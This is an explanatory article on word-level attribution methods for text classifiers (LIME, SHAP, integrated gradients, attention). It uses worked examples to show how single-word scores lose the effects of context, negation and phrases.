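# Word-level explanations of text models and the context they leave out

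## What a list of important words says and does not say

Word-level explanation methods score each word in a model's input text by its contribution to the model's output. They belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. A display highlights or lists the words with the highest scores. Engineers use these lists to check what a model relies on. Some researchers, for instance in political science and linguistics, also use them to learn about the people who wrote the texts.

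Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained models to classify Amazon product reviews as positive or negative and found that the word "problems" predicted a positive review. The association makes sense because satisfied buyers write "no more problems" or "without any problems", but a list of important words shows "problems" without the words that reverse its meaning.

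### Classifiers, tokens and vectors

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes: spam or not spam, positive or negative, one political party or another. Most classifiers learn from examples. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, describe the usual recipe. People label a set of texts with the correct classes, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit the labels. In logistic regression, one of the simplest models in wide use, these numbers are one weight per feature, and a feature can be as plain as the count of a certain word. The model multiplies each count by its weight and adds up the results:

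z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is the count of word i, wᵢ its weight and b a constant. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns z into the probability of the positive class. A positive weight pushes every text that contains the word towards that class. One would expect a high weight for "awesome" and a very negative one for "abysmal". In a model of this kind used by Qu and colleagues, "problems" got a positive weight.

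Larger models receive text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pieces let a model handle words that never occurred in its training texts. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, a model can take in "lower" as "low" plus "er". Most English words are a single token, but words in other languages are split more often. In another of the textbook's examples, a 16-word Spanish sentence from a recipe becomes 33 tokens, and *hondo* ("deep") splits into "h" and "ondo". A ranked list of such fragments leaves out the whole word as well as the sentence around it.

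Most current language models are transformers, networks that represent each token as a vector (a long row of numbers) and update it, layer after layer, with information from the other tokens in the text. The result is a contextual representation, so "bank" gets a different vector in a sentence about a custodial account than in one about a river. Older methods gave a word the same vector everywhere. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) reproduce a plot of the vectors that BERT, a widely used transformer, computes for "die" in many sentences. The English verb, the singular of "dice" and the German article form separate clusters.

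To turn BERT into a classifier, an engineer puts a special marker in front of the text and trains a small classifier on the marker's final vector, which carries information about the whole text. Such a model has no fixed weight for the word "problems", because BERT computes different vectors for it in "no more problems" and "endless problems".

### One text or a whole class

An attribution score is the number that a method gives to a token. *Interpreto* (2025), which describes a software library that computes these scores, defines attribution as estimating how much each input feature contributes to a prediction. Some methods change the text and measure how the output changes, while others use the derivatives of the output with respect to the input.

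A set of word scores for one text is a local explanation. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the popular method LIME, requires a local explanation to match the model's behaviour only on texts close to the one being explained. The paper warns that a word that matters there may not matter to the model in general, and vice versa.

A class-level explanation summarises many local ones, usually as a ranked list of words for each class. In *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions*, Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2021) built such lists for registers, the different kinds of text found on the web. They scored the words in individual texts, pooled the scores and filtered out spurious keywords. Logistic regression needs no pooling because a word has the same weight in every text. Qu and colleagues simply took the 200 words with the highest weights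 and the 200 with the lowest.

A list of important words for a whole class leaves out the context around each word. When "problems" is highlighted in a single review, readers can still see "no more" beside it, but the list for the class shows only "problems."

### Three claims behind one word

Someone who finds "problems" on the list for positive reviews may draw any of these conclusions:

1. About the model: its output on a given text depends on this word.
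2. About the texts: the word is commoner in positive reviews than in negative ones.
3. About the writers: people who write positive reviews hold or mean a certain thing, here something to do with having problems.

The conclusions feel like one thought. They are separate claims, and the evidence for one can be perfectly good while the next is false.

In logistic regression, a word's weight reflects what the word adds to the prediction given the other words in the review, so it may not match how often the word occurs in each class. An invented example has 300 reviews, half of them positive, and a model whose only input is whether "problems" and "refund" occur.

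| Words in the review | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90 | 60 |
| "problems" only | 30 | 10 |
| "refund" only | 10 | 40 |
| Both | 20 | 40 |

"Problems" occurs in 50 positive reviews and 50 negative ones, so it is equally common in both classes. Among the reviews without "refund", however, the odds of a positive review are 90:60 when "problems" is absent and 30:10 when it is present. Among those with "refund", the odds are 10:40 and 20:40. The odds double in both groups, so logistic regression fitted to these counts gives "problems" a weight of ln 2, about 0.69. Deleting the word from a review therefore lowers the predicted probability that the review is positive, even though the word is no more common in positive reviews. This happens because "problems" tends to appear with "refund", which is strong evidence of a complaint. The weight therefore can't show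 whether "problems" is more common in real positive Amazon reviews, which can only be found by counting reviews.

Statisticians call a variable a suppressor if it improves a prediction but has no association with the thing predicted. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) gives a minimal example. A model has to recover a signal z from two inputs, x₁ = z + η, which is the signal plus some noise, and x₂ = η, which is the noise alone. x₂ by itself contains no information about z, but x₁ − x₂ = z, so a good model relies heavily on x₂.

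Various popular attribution methods systematically give suppressor variables nonzero scores, as *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) takes the strict view that a feature should count as important only if it has a real statistical relation to the target. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right kind of explanation depends on who needs it. An applicant who wants to change a model's decision needs an explanation that is true to the model, while a scientist looking for discoveries in gene data needs one that is true to the data. For word lists, the more permissive view seems right. A high score for a suppressor word can describe the model correctly, and it becomes an error when someone takes it for a fact about the texts.

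Drawing conclusions about the writers from their texts is, if anything, less safe. Even if a count showed that "problems" was more common in positive reviews, it would not follow that satisfied buyers had problems with the product. "No more problems" suggests a buyer who had trouble before, perhaps with an older product, while "without any problems" suggests no trouble at all. Other words in the study by Qu and colleagues take still more background knowledge to interpret. In reviews of car products, "fit" is evidence of a negative review. They explain that buyers complain when a part does not fit and rarely praise one that does. "Minutes" is evidence of a positive review for car products, where it goes with quick installation, and of a negative review for pet products, where it goes with things that broke almost at once.

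Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and Atheism with 94% accuracy on messages held back from training. One of the words it relied on was "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those texts belonged to the Atheism class. The word came from the message headers and has no connection with anyone's beliefs.

The same gap can lead to a false accusation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines a classifier of toxic comments and finds that it wrongly flags some comments that are not toxic in context. In these cases, the explanation puts the weight on a single trigger, such as a swear word or a piece of political jargon. If the scores are right, they identify what set off the classifier. A moderator who took the highlighted word as proof of the commenter's hostility would repeat the classifier's mistake.

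The third claim is especially tempting with political texts, because people often study them to learn what parties think. *Automating Political Bias Prediction* (2016) correlates words in German parliamentary speeches with the speaker's party. The conservative CDU/CSU often used words for security, and words for competitiveness and development, which the paper relates to a pro-economy attitude. The paper concedes that such interpretations are problematic because they neglect the context in which speakers used the words. The reading is plausible, but a good part of its support comes from already knowing the party's policies.

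*XAI in Computational Linguistics* (2023), a study of speeches on migration in the Slovenian parliament, treats its lists of "leftist" and "rightist" words as a starting point for qualitative work. It leaves open whether the words carry the main message of a sentence or are mostly a matter of style. It also notes that some speakers often refer to their opponents by party abbreviation. A party's name can therefore be a good predictor of speeches by the party's opponents, and it would be a mistake to read it as a sign of allegiance.

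### Two ways to lose the context

The missing "no more" can disappear at two different points, and a ranked list looks the same in either case.

The model may have used surrounding words that the list leaves out. A transformer can do this because its vector for each word depends on the neighbouring words. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) gives a sentiment example with the phrase "very little positive", in which "positive" alone would mislead. The paper's method, Grad-ELLM, highlights all three words, but a list of single words would separate them again. LIME, in its usual form for text, works with the presence or absence of single words, even if the model it explains uses a much richer representation.

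*Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers* (2023) includes word clouds of the 50 top tokens for sentences from film reviews that a transformer classed as positive. Depending on the scoring method, the clouds contain "terribly", "dumb", "stupid" and "tedious". Perhaps the reviewers wrote phrases like "never tedious" and the model used "never". The model may also have misclassified those sentences, or the scores may be wrong. A reader can't tell which explanation is right from the word cloud alone.

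The other possibility is that the model never had the context, as happened with "problems". Qu and colleagues removed stop words, the very common words that many text tools discard before counting, and gave their models the remaining single words without their order. One widely distributed stop-word list, scikit-learn's *stop_words.py*, contains "no", "more", "any" and "without". Under that list, "This charger gave me no problems" and "This charger gave me problems" both become "charger", "gave" and "problems", so the model has to give them the same probability.

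Keeping the stop words would not have solved this. "No" would have had its own weight, the same in "no problems" as in "no good", and "problems" would still have had one weight for all its uses. Such a model has nothing that represents the phrase "no more problems". The word "problems" stands in for a pattern in the training reviews, and it helps the model predict. The classifiers scored at least 0.90 on F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1. When Qu and colleagues asked people to make sense of puzzling words like this one, they used only words whose removal made the predictions significantly worse. "Star" is a similar case. It is evidence of a negative review, and one participant in their study suggested that this is because the singular is less likely to be praise than the plural in "five stars".

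A classifier that counts single words has not learned that "no more problems" is praise, even though the phrase helps explain how "problems" got onto its list of important words. The word has the same effect on the output whatever comes before it, so the explanation for that effect has to come from the reviews the model learned from. A transformer might have learned that the phrase is praise, but it might not have, since it can rely on one word and make little use of the neighbouring words available to it. An analyst can put "no more" in front of "problems" and see whether the word's effect on the transformer's output changes.

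## How a word gets its score

Since a transformer has no fixed weight for a word like "problems", an explanation method must score the word separately in each text. Three widely used methods, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, compare the model's output on the real text with its output on versions with words missing. They differ mostly in what counts as "missing", so the same word in the same text can get a different score from each.

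### LIME

LIME works with any model that returns a number for a text, usually the probability of a class, and uses only that number, not the model's internals. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) describes the standard software step by step. The software makes 5,000 copies of the text. For each copy, it draws a random number between 1 and the number of distinct words, then deletes that many distinct words at random. It deletes every occurrence of a chosen word, so if "good" occurs ten times in a review, all ten are removed. LIME then runs the model on every copy and records the output.

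Copies closer to the original count for more. If t is the share of distinct words missing from a copy, its weight is

π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / 2ν²)

where ν, the bandwidth, is 0.25 by default. For a review of ten distinct words, a copy with one word missing has a weight of 0.98, a copy with five missing 0.50, and a copy with nine missing 0.02.

The last step is a linear fit. LIME looks for the numbers β₀, β₁, …, β_d that make this sum as small as possible:

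Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − β₁zᵢ₁ − … − β_d zᵢ_d)²

Here yᵢ is the model's output on copy i, and zᵢⱼ is 1 if copy i contains word j and 0 if it doesn't. The score of word j is βⱼ, which is roughly how much the output rises when the word is present, averaged over copies that lack various other words. The software also penalises large coefficients slightly, but this hardly matters with thousands of copies and a few dozen words.

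In the original design by Ribeiro and colleagues, LIME first selects a fixed number of words and then fits the line using only those words. It explained one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop.

Most of the copies differ greatly from the original. For the ten-word review, only about one copy in ten is missing a single word, and the average copy has lost more than half its words. Because the deletions are random, a second run can also give different scores, an instability that *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (Zia and Malik, 2026) mentions as well documented. A straight line may also fit badly. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the text, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest estimating the quality of the fit on the copies and showing it to the user.

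### What the theory of LIME covers

Mardaoui and Garreau wanted to know whether LIME gives sensible scores for models so simple that the right answer is obvious. They first prove that, with enough copies, the scores settle around fixed values that depend only on the model, the text and LIME's settings. The number of copies the theorem requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, and it contains a factor of e^(10/ν²). At the default bandwidth ν, that factor is e¹⁶⁰, a number with 70 digits, so the theorem guarantees nothing about 5,000 copies. In their experiments, however, scores from 100 runs matched the predicted values well, which suggests that 5,000 copies are enough.

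If one model is the sum of two others, each word's predicted LIME score is the sum of its predicted scores for those two models. A random forest averages many decision trees, so each word's predicted score for the forest is the average of its predicted scores for the trees.

If a model outputs 1 when a certain word is present and 0 otherwise, LIME gives that word a score of 1 and every other word a score of 0. If the model requires several words at once, each of them gets a large score and the remaining words get small ones. Mardaoui and Garreau applied LIME to a small decision tree that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". On a Yelp review of 35 distinct words, those three words got high scores and the others got scores near zero. "Food" got the highest score because it is enough by itself to make the tree output 1.

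For a model that outputs 1 only when "no" and "problems" are both present, the same formulas give each of those two words a score of about 0.5 if the text is long and the bandwidth is wide. These scores describe the model reasonably well, but a reader who sees +0.5 for "problems" can't tell that the word affects the output only when "no" is also present.

The other proof covers linear models that use TF-IDF, a word count scaled up for words that are rare in the collection. In these models, a word's LIME score is about 1.36 times the product of its coefficient and its TF-IDF value. The proof assumes an infinitely wide bandwidth, though experiments at the default setting agree with the result. It also assumes that the model's output is linear, which in logistic regression holds for z but not for the probability that LIME usually explains.

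So the proofs cover models that people can understand without LIME. They rule out some embarrassing failures, but they don't cover transformers or the step that selects a few words before the fit. Mardaoui and Garreau also warn about the bandwidth ν, which they know of no principled way to choose. In one of their examples, the score of "came" is negative when ν is about 0.1 and positive when it is above 0.2.

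### SHAP

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to the inputs of a model and called the result SHAP. For a text, the players are the tokens, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output on the full text and its output when every token is hidden.

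Suppose the tokens come out of hiding one at a time. Each one changes the output when it appears, by an amount that depends on which tokens are already visible. A token's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of tokens, and the sum runs over every set S of tokens that leaves out token i. |S| is the number of tokens in S, and v(S) is the output when only those tokens are visible. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the tokens in S appear before token i.

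A hypothetical classifier estimates the probability that a review is positive. For the two-word text "no problems", it outputs 0.5 with both words hidden, 0.4 with only "no" visible, 0.2 with only "problems" visible and 0.9 with both visible. Revealing "problems" first changes the output by 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and revealing it second changes the output by 0.9 − 0.4 = +0.5. Its Shapley value is the average of these two changes, +0.1. For "no", the changes are −0.1 and +0.7, so its Shapley value is +0.3.

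The two scores add up to 0.4, the rise from 0.5 to 0.9. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that Shapley values are the only scores that add up in this way and meet two other conditions: a feature missing from the input scores zero, and a feature's score never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination of other features.

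The proof takes v as given, but for text, v is the hard part. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output given the visible features. For "gave me ____ problems", that means averaging the output over everything that might fill the gap, weighted by how likely each option is given the visible words. This average is hard to compute, so they allow an approximation that treats the features as independent and fills the gap without regard to the visible words.

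The usual software departs further from the definition. According to its documentation, SHAP's text masker hides a token by replacing it with the model's own mask token, or with "…" if the model has none. It can also replace a run of hidden tokens with a single mask. It produces only one version of each damaged text, so in practice the "expected output" is the model's output on one text with blanks in it, with no averaging.

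Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the full definition and the independence shortcut agree only when the features are independent, which words in a sentence never are. Under the full definition, a word the model ignores can still get a score if its presence raises the probability of another word that the model does use. Such a score partly reflects how people write, so it can't show whether the model's output depends on the word.

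Exact Shapley values are also impractical to compute for texts of ordinary length. A text of 20 tokens has 1,048,576 sets of visible tokens, and one of 100 tokens has more than 10³⁰. Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose approximation, Kernel SHAP, samples some of these sets and fits a linear model, much as LIME does but with different weights. For a ten-token text, versions with one or nine tokens visible each get a weight of 0.1, while a version with five visible gets 0.0014. LIME, by contrast, gives almost no weight to nearly empty texts. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's weights do not produce Shapley values, so its scores need not add up to the output. Another routine in the SHAP library hides tokens in nested groups, which reduces the running time from exponential to quadratic in the number of tokens.

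Because the library's text masker hides tokens by position, two occurrences of a word can get different scores. In *Spanish-language text classification for environmental evidence synthesis using multilingual pre-trained models*, Berdejo-Espinola, Hajas and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to find studies of conservation measures. In one document that it classified correctly, one occurrence of *biodiversidad* scored +0.023 and another −0.115. They suggest that the nearby word *conservar* ("to preserve") may explain the positive score, but this is a guess, since the scores don't identify the neighbour responsible. LIME's standard setting would have deleted both occurrences together and given the word one score.

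The scale of the model's output can also change how words rank. The scores in that study are in units of the classifier's decision score, while the example code in SHAP's *Using custom functions and tokenizers* converts probabilities into log-odds, the z of logistic regression. A rise of one percentage point in probability adds about 0.04 to the log-odds when it goes from 0.50 to 0.51, but about 0.70 when it goes from 0.98 to 0.99.

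### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients needs access to the inside of the model. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input number changes slightly. In a text model, the input numbers are the entries of the token vectors. Multiplying each entry by its gradient gives a quick attribution score but can miss an obvious effect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a model whose output equals its input x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets a score of zero, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0.

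Their remedy is to collect gradients along the whole way from a baseline input x′ to the real input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the input minus the baseline, which is 2, gives a score of 1, the full change in the output.

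The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. For text, a token's score is the sum of the scores of all the entries in its vector, so the token scores add up to the same total.

Sundararajan and colleagues used the method on a model that classifies questions by the type of answer they need. It credited "how many" in numerical questions, as one would hope. But in a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley, it showed that the model used "charles" as a trigger for the yes/no category.

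Software replaces the integral with a sum over a number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the true value, but they needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. If the scores don't add up to F(x) − F(x′), as completeness requires, the analyst should use more steps. Passing this check doesn't mean that the baseline is good, because completeness holds for every baseline.

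The baseline is the more important choice. If the output is 0.9 on a text and 0.1 on the baseline, the scores add up to 0.8. If the output on the baseline is 0.6, they add up to only 0.3. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives an output near zero. For text, they use vectors filled with zeros, an input that no real text produces. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of length zero is the extreme case of an unimportant word.

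*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) compares four baselines for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT: all zeros, the vector of the mask token, the vector of the padding token that fills up short texts, and the mean of all the model's input vectors. Each baseline kept the markers for the start, end and padding of the text unchanged, so that these would get no score.

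They also describe a sequential variant, which replaces only one word with the mask and keeps the rest of the text intact. The scores are no longer complete for the text as a whole, but completeness still holds for the single word. Its score should therefore equal the change in the output when the mask replaces it, which an analyst could get by running the model twice.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can disagree even on a very simple function. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, whose baselines are both 0 and whose real values are 1 and 3. Sundararajan and colleagues calculate that integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one at every point on the straight line from the baseline to the real values. The Shapley value gives each input half the credit, because neither raises the output without the other. They call a preference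 for either answer somewhat subjective, which seems right. They also suspect that Shapley values suffer from combinations of hidden and visible inputs unlike anything in the training data. Integrated gradients has a similar weakness, because halfway along the line each token's vector corresponds to no word.

### From pieces of words to words

LIME deletes whole words before the model splits them into tokens, so it scores words directly. SHAP's text masker and integrated gradients normally score the model's tokens, so anyone who wants word scores has to combine them, such as the scores for "h" and "ondo" in *hondo*.

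The natural rule is to add the scores of a word's pieces, because the word scores then still add up to the change in the output. If "h" scores +0.3 and "ondo" −0.1, *hondo* gets +0.2. Taking the mean (+0.1) or the larger score (+0.3) would not preserve that total. Addition does affect how words rank, since a word in five pieces has five scores to add, and taking the mean avoids this.

For integrated gradients, the sum of a word's token scores equals the score the word would get if treated as a unit from the start, because all the vectors move along the same line either way. With Shapley values, the two can differ. For example, a model might receive *plato hondo* ("soup plate") as the tokens "plato", "h" and "ondo", and output 1 if all three are present and 0 otherwise. Each token gets 1/3, so *hondo* gets 2/3 and *plato* 1/3. If the software hides whole words instead, each word gets 1/2.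 The SHAP library accepts a custom tokenizer, so an analyst who wants word scores can have it hide whole words.

### Attention weights

An attention layer computes a weighted average of the vectors for the tokens in a text. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so they are easy to display as highlighting, and they require no extra computation. A high weight does not necessarily mean that a word was important to the model's output, even though the weights can look like a built-in explanation.

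Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this reading on LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes a text token by token. They reasoned that attention weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) recounts that neither held consistently. The weights agreed poorly with gradients and with the effect of leaving out single words. When Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights, or searched for very different ones, they often got nearly the same output.

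Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first result but disputed the second, because Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text without training a model that would produce them. An average film review has 179 tokens and the model outputs a single number, so, unsurprisingly, many sets of weights produce the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a set of weights can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

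"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether attention mattered by giving every token the same weight. On a news dataset, this lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention contributed almost nothing there and could hardly explain the predictions. For predicting diabetes from hospital notes, the score fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

They then passed the learned weights to a simpler network that handles each token without its neighbours. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.753 with the LSTM's weights and 0.404 with equal weights. They had also trained a model to give similar predictions with different attention. Its weights mostly did much worse than the originals, scoring 0.503 for diabetes and 0.700 for film reviews, where the original weights scored 0.905. On a third task, predicting the type of anaemia, they did as well as the originals (0.932 against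 0.931). So learned attention often contains information about which tokens matter, but a different set of weights can sometimes be just as useful.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They changed attention weights in trained classifiers and found that attention is only a noisy predictor of importance. Rankings that used gradients sometimes predicted the effect of a change better than the size of the weights did.

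By the time an LSTM or a transformer computes an attention weight, the vector at "problems" may contain information from "no", so a high weight at that position is not necessarily a high weight for the word itself. Transformers also have many sets of weights. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 sets each, and an analyst has to decide which of the 144 to show or how to average them. Researchers have proposed corrections, such as taking the length of the vectors into account. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several, and also reports the question of why anyone should repair attention when methods designed to measure importance already exist.

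Whether attention explains a model's predictions is still an open question. *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025) describes it as debated, but notes that attention visualizations are still used for biomedical texts. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) also calls it contested, and extends the tests to models that generate text because most of the early evidence came from classifiers. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses attention over the sentences of a legal case as a partial explanation, and checks it by removing the sentences with the highest weights and running the model again. This seems a sensible way to use attention, since the weights only suggest which sentences matter and removing them provides the evidence.

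### What counts as absent

Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a study should report its choices along with its scores. For text, the easiest choice to overlook is how to make a word "absent". Deleting "no" from "This charger gave me no problems" leaves a fluent complaint. If a mask replaces the word, a model may treat the gap as a probable "no". If a vector of zeros replaces it, the position contains no word at all. The score for "no" can be large under one treatment and small under another, and both scores can be correct.

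| Method | What stands in for the absent word | The other words meanwhile | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Nothing: LIME deletes every occurrence | LIME deletes a random selection of them too | The word's coefficient in a line fitted to the outputs on damaged copies |
| SHAP as Lundberg and Lee define it | Whatever could stand there, averaged by how likely it is given the visible words | Visible in some combinations, unknown in others | The average change in the expected output when the word becomes known |
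| SHAP's text masker | A mask token or "…" | Visible in some combinations, masked in others | The average change in the output when the token replaces a blank |
| Integrated gradients | A baseline vector, often all zeros | They move from the baseline to their real vectors at the same time | The token's share of the difference between the output on the text and on the baseline |
| Sequential integrated gradients | The vector of the mask token | They stay as they are | The change in the output when the word replaces a mask in an otherwise intact text |
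| Attention weights | No word is absent | They share a total weight of 1 with the word | The weight of one position in an average inside the model |

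## Why one score per word cannot hold the effect of a phrase

LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients give each word or token one number. Even in a two-word review, a word's effect can change with its neighbour. When it does, that number combines several effects, and a reader can't separate them.

### The arithmetic of "not bad"

Suppose a sentiment model outputs positive numbers for praise and negative ones for criticism. It outputs 0 for the empty text, −0.2 for "not", −0.8 for "bad" and +0.4 for "not bad".

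A word's Shapley value is the average of the changes it makes to the output when it is added first and when it is added second. Adding "bad" first changes the output by −0.8, and adding it after "not" changes the output by 0.4 − (−0.2) = +0.6, so its Shapley value is −0.1. Adding "not" first changes the output by −0.2, and adding it after "bad" changes the output by 0.4 − (−0.8) = +1.2, so its Shapley value is +0.5.

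Deleting one word at a time from the full phrase measures each word's effect only when it is added second, so it gives +1.2 for "not" and +0.6 for "bad". "Bad" therefore counts slightly against the review under one method and clearly in its favour under the other. Both calculations are correct. "Bad" is harsh criticism on its own, but removing it from this phrase would lower the output from +0.4 to −0.2.

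If the two words simply added up, "not bad" would get −0.2 − 0.8 = −1.0. The gap between that and the real output is the interaction:

v(not bad) − v(not) − v(bad) + v(empty) = 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.4

The interaction, 1.4, is larger than any of the four outputs, but neither method shows it separately. The Shapley value adds half of it to each word's score (−0.2 + 0.7 = +0.5 and −0.8 + 0.7 = −0.1). Deletion adds all of it to each word's score, so the scores sum to 1.8 instead of 0.4.

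A second model outputs 0 for the empty text, +0.5 for "not", −0.1 for "bad" and +0.4 for "not bad". Its outputs for the two words add up to its output for the phrase, so the interaction is zero. The Shapley values are still the same as before, so nobody could use them to tell the two models apart, even though deleting "bad" would raise this model's output to +0.5 and lower the first model's to −0.2.

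A linear fit has the same trouble. With equal weight on all four texts, the best fit starts at −0.35, adds 0.5 if "not" is present and subtracts 0.1 if "bad" is present:

| Visible text | Model's output | Linear fit | Error of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| "not" | −0.2 | +0.15 | +0.35 |
| "bad" | −0.8 | −0.45 | +0.35 |
| "not bad" | +0.4 | +0.05 | −0.35 |

The linear formula misses every value by 0.35, a quarter of the interaction. LIME weights the texts unequally, which would change the individual errors, but no choice of weights removes them all, because the interaction of two words in a linear formula is always zero.

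Trained models produce the same puzzle. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress", where methods that score single words give "never" and "fails" positive scores. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei et al., 2019) describes the opposite case, in which "interesting" gets a negative score because removing it from "not interesting" makes the text less negative.

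### Idioms, sarcasm, quotations and double meanings

The effect of an idiom can depend on more than two words. Suppose a model outputs 1 when "piece", "of" and "cake" are all present and 0 otherwise. Each word gets a Shapley value of 1/3, which suggests to a reader that "of" slightly raises the output by itself. But the output is 0 if any of the three words is missing, so the whole effect belongs to the three words together.

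Sarcasm often depends on words that are far apart. In "Great battery. It lasted a full ten minutes", the second sentence turns "great" into a complaint, but only for a reader who knows how long a battery should last. Reported speech has a similar effect. In "The seller promised a perfect fit", the praise comes from the seller, and the buyer will probably go on to disagree.

Some words have more than one sense. "Cheap" is praise in "cheap price" but criticism in "cheap plastic". If a review contains both phrases, LIME's single score for "cheap" blends two opposite effects.

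These points describe English, and a given model may have learned none of them. A logistic regression on word counts has no interactions in z, even when the text is full of idioms. A transformer can have them because it uses the surrounding words to build each word's vector.

### What the vector at one position contains

After a few layers of a transformer, the vector where "bad" stands is a mixture of "bad", "not" and the rest of the sentence.

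Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured the mixing in BERT. They calculated how strongly the vector at each position responds to a small change in each input token, then turned these responses into shares that add up to 100%. They used 408 examples averaging 58 tokens. A token's median share in the vector at its own position was 30.6% after the first of BERT's 12 layers, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. After the last layer, 30% of tokens were not the largest contributor to the vector at their own position.

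These shares measure sensitivity, and 10.7% is about six times the 1.7% that each token would have if all 58 contributed equally. Brunner and colleagues could also still identify the tokens behind 93% of the last-layer vectors, using a learned linear transformation followed by a search for the closest input token in the same text. So the vector at "bad" can still be recognised as that of "bad" while it also contains a good deal of "not". Most of the context came from nearby tokens in both early and late layers, and a negation is usually near the word it negates.

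LIME and SHAP avoid the confusion that this mixing causes for attention weights because they hide words at the input, so hiding "not" removes its influence from every position. But the score for "bad" then covers everything that "bad" changes in the network, including the vector at "not". The display shows that score on "bad", even though the effect may have occurred at another position.

### Scores for pairs and larger sets

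One remedy is to give the interaction a score of its own. In a longer text, the interaction of two words depends on which other words are visible, so the Shapley interaction index averages it over all the possibilities:

φᵢⱼ = Σ_T [ |T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T) ]

The sum runs over every set T of tokens that leaves out i and j. For a two-word text, T can only be empty, and the formula gives 1.4 for "not bad".

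This index can't be added to the ordinary Shapley values, because each of those already contains half of the interaction. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) describe *shapiq*, a software package with several versions of the index that do add up to the model's output. For "not bad", all the versions give −0.2 to "not", −0.8 to "bad" and +1.4 to the pair. In longer texts they give different numbers, because an explanation that stops at pairs has to include the effects of larger sets in its scores, and each version divides them differently. Muschalik and colleagues warn that choosing the wrong version can mislead. In their tests, adding pair scores to the single scores made explanations much better at predicting the model's output on masked inputs.

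A positive interaction is called synergy and a negative one redundancy. These names suit words that raise the output, but they can mislead for words that lower it. Suppose "terrible" alone scores −0.8, "awful" alone scores −0.8 and the two together score −0.9. The second word adds almost nothing, which would ordinarily count as redundancy, but the interaction is −0.9 + 0.8 + 0.8 = +0.7. "Not bad" also has a positive interaction, but there "not" reverses the effect of "bad". An analyst therefore needs the separate outputs as well as the interaction to tell a reversal from a repetition.

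The number of terms is also a problem. A review of 500 words has 124,750 pairs and more than 20 million sets of three. Muschalik and colleagues reasonably worry that such explanations could overload readers with information.

### Scores for phrases

A text has fewer phrases to score than arbitrary sets of words. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced contextual decomposition, a method designed for LSTMs that scores any phrase the analyst picks by tracking its contribution through the network. The method splits every vector inside the network into a sum β + γ, where β comes from the phrase alone and γ involves at least one word outside it.

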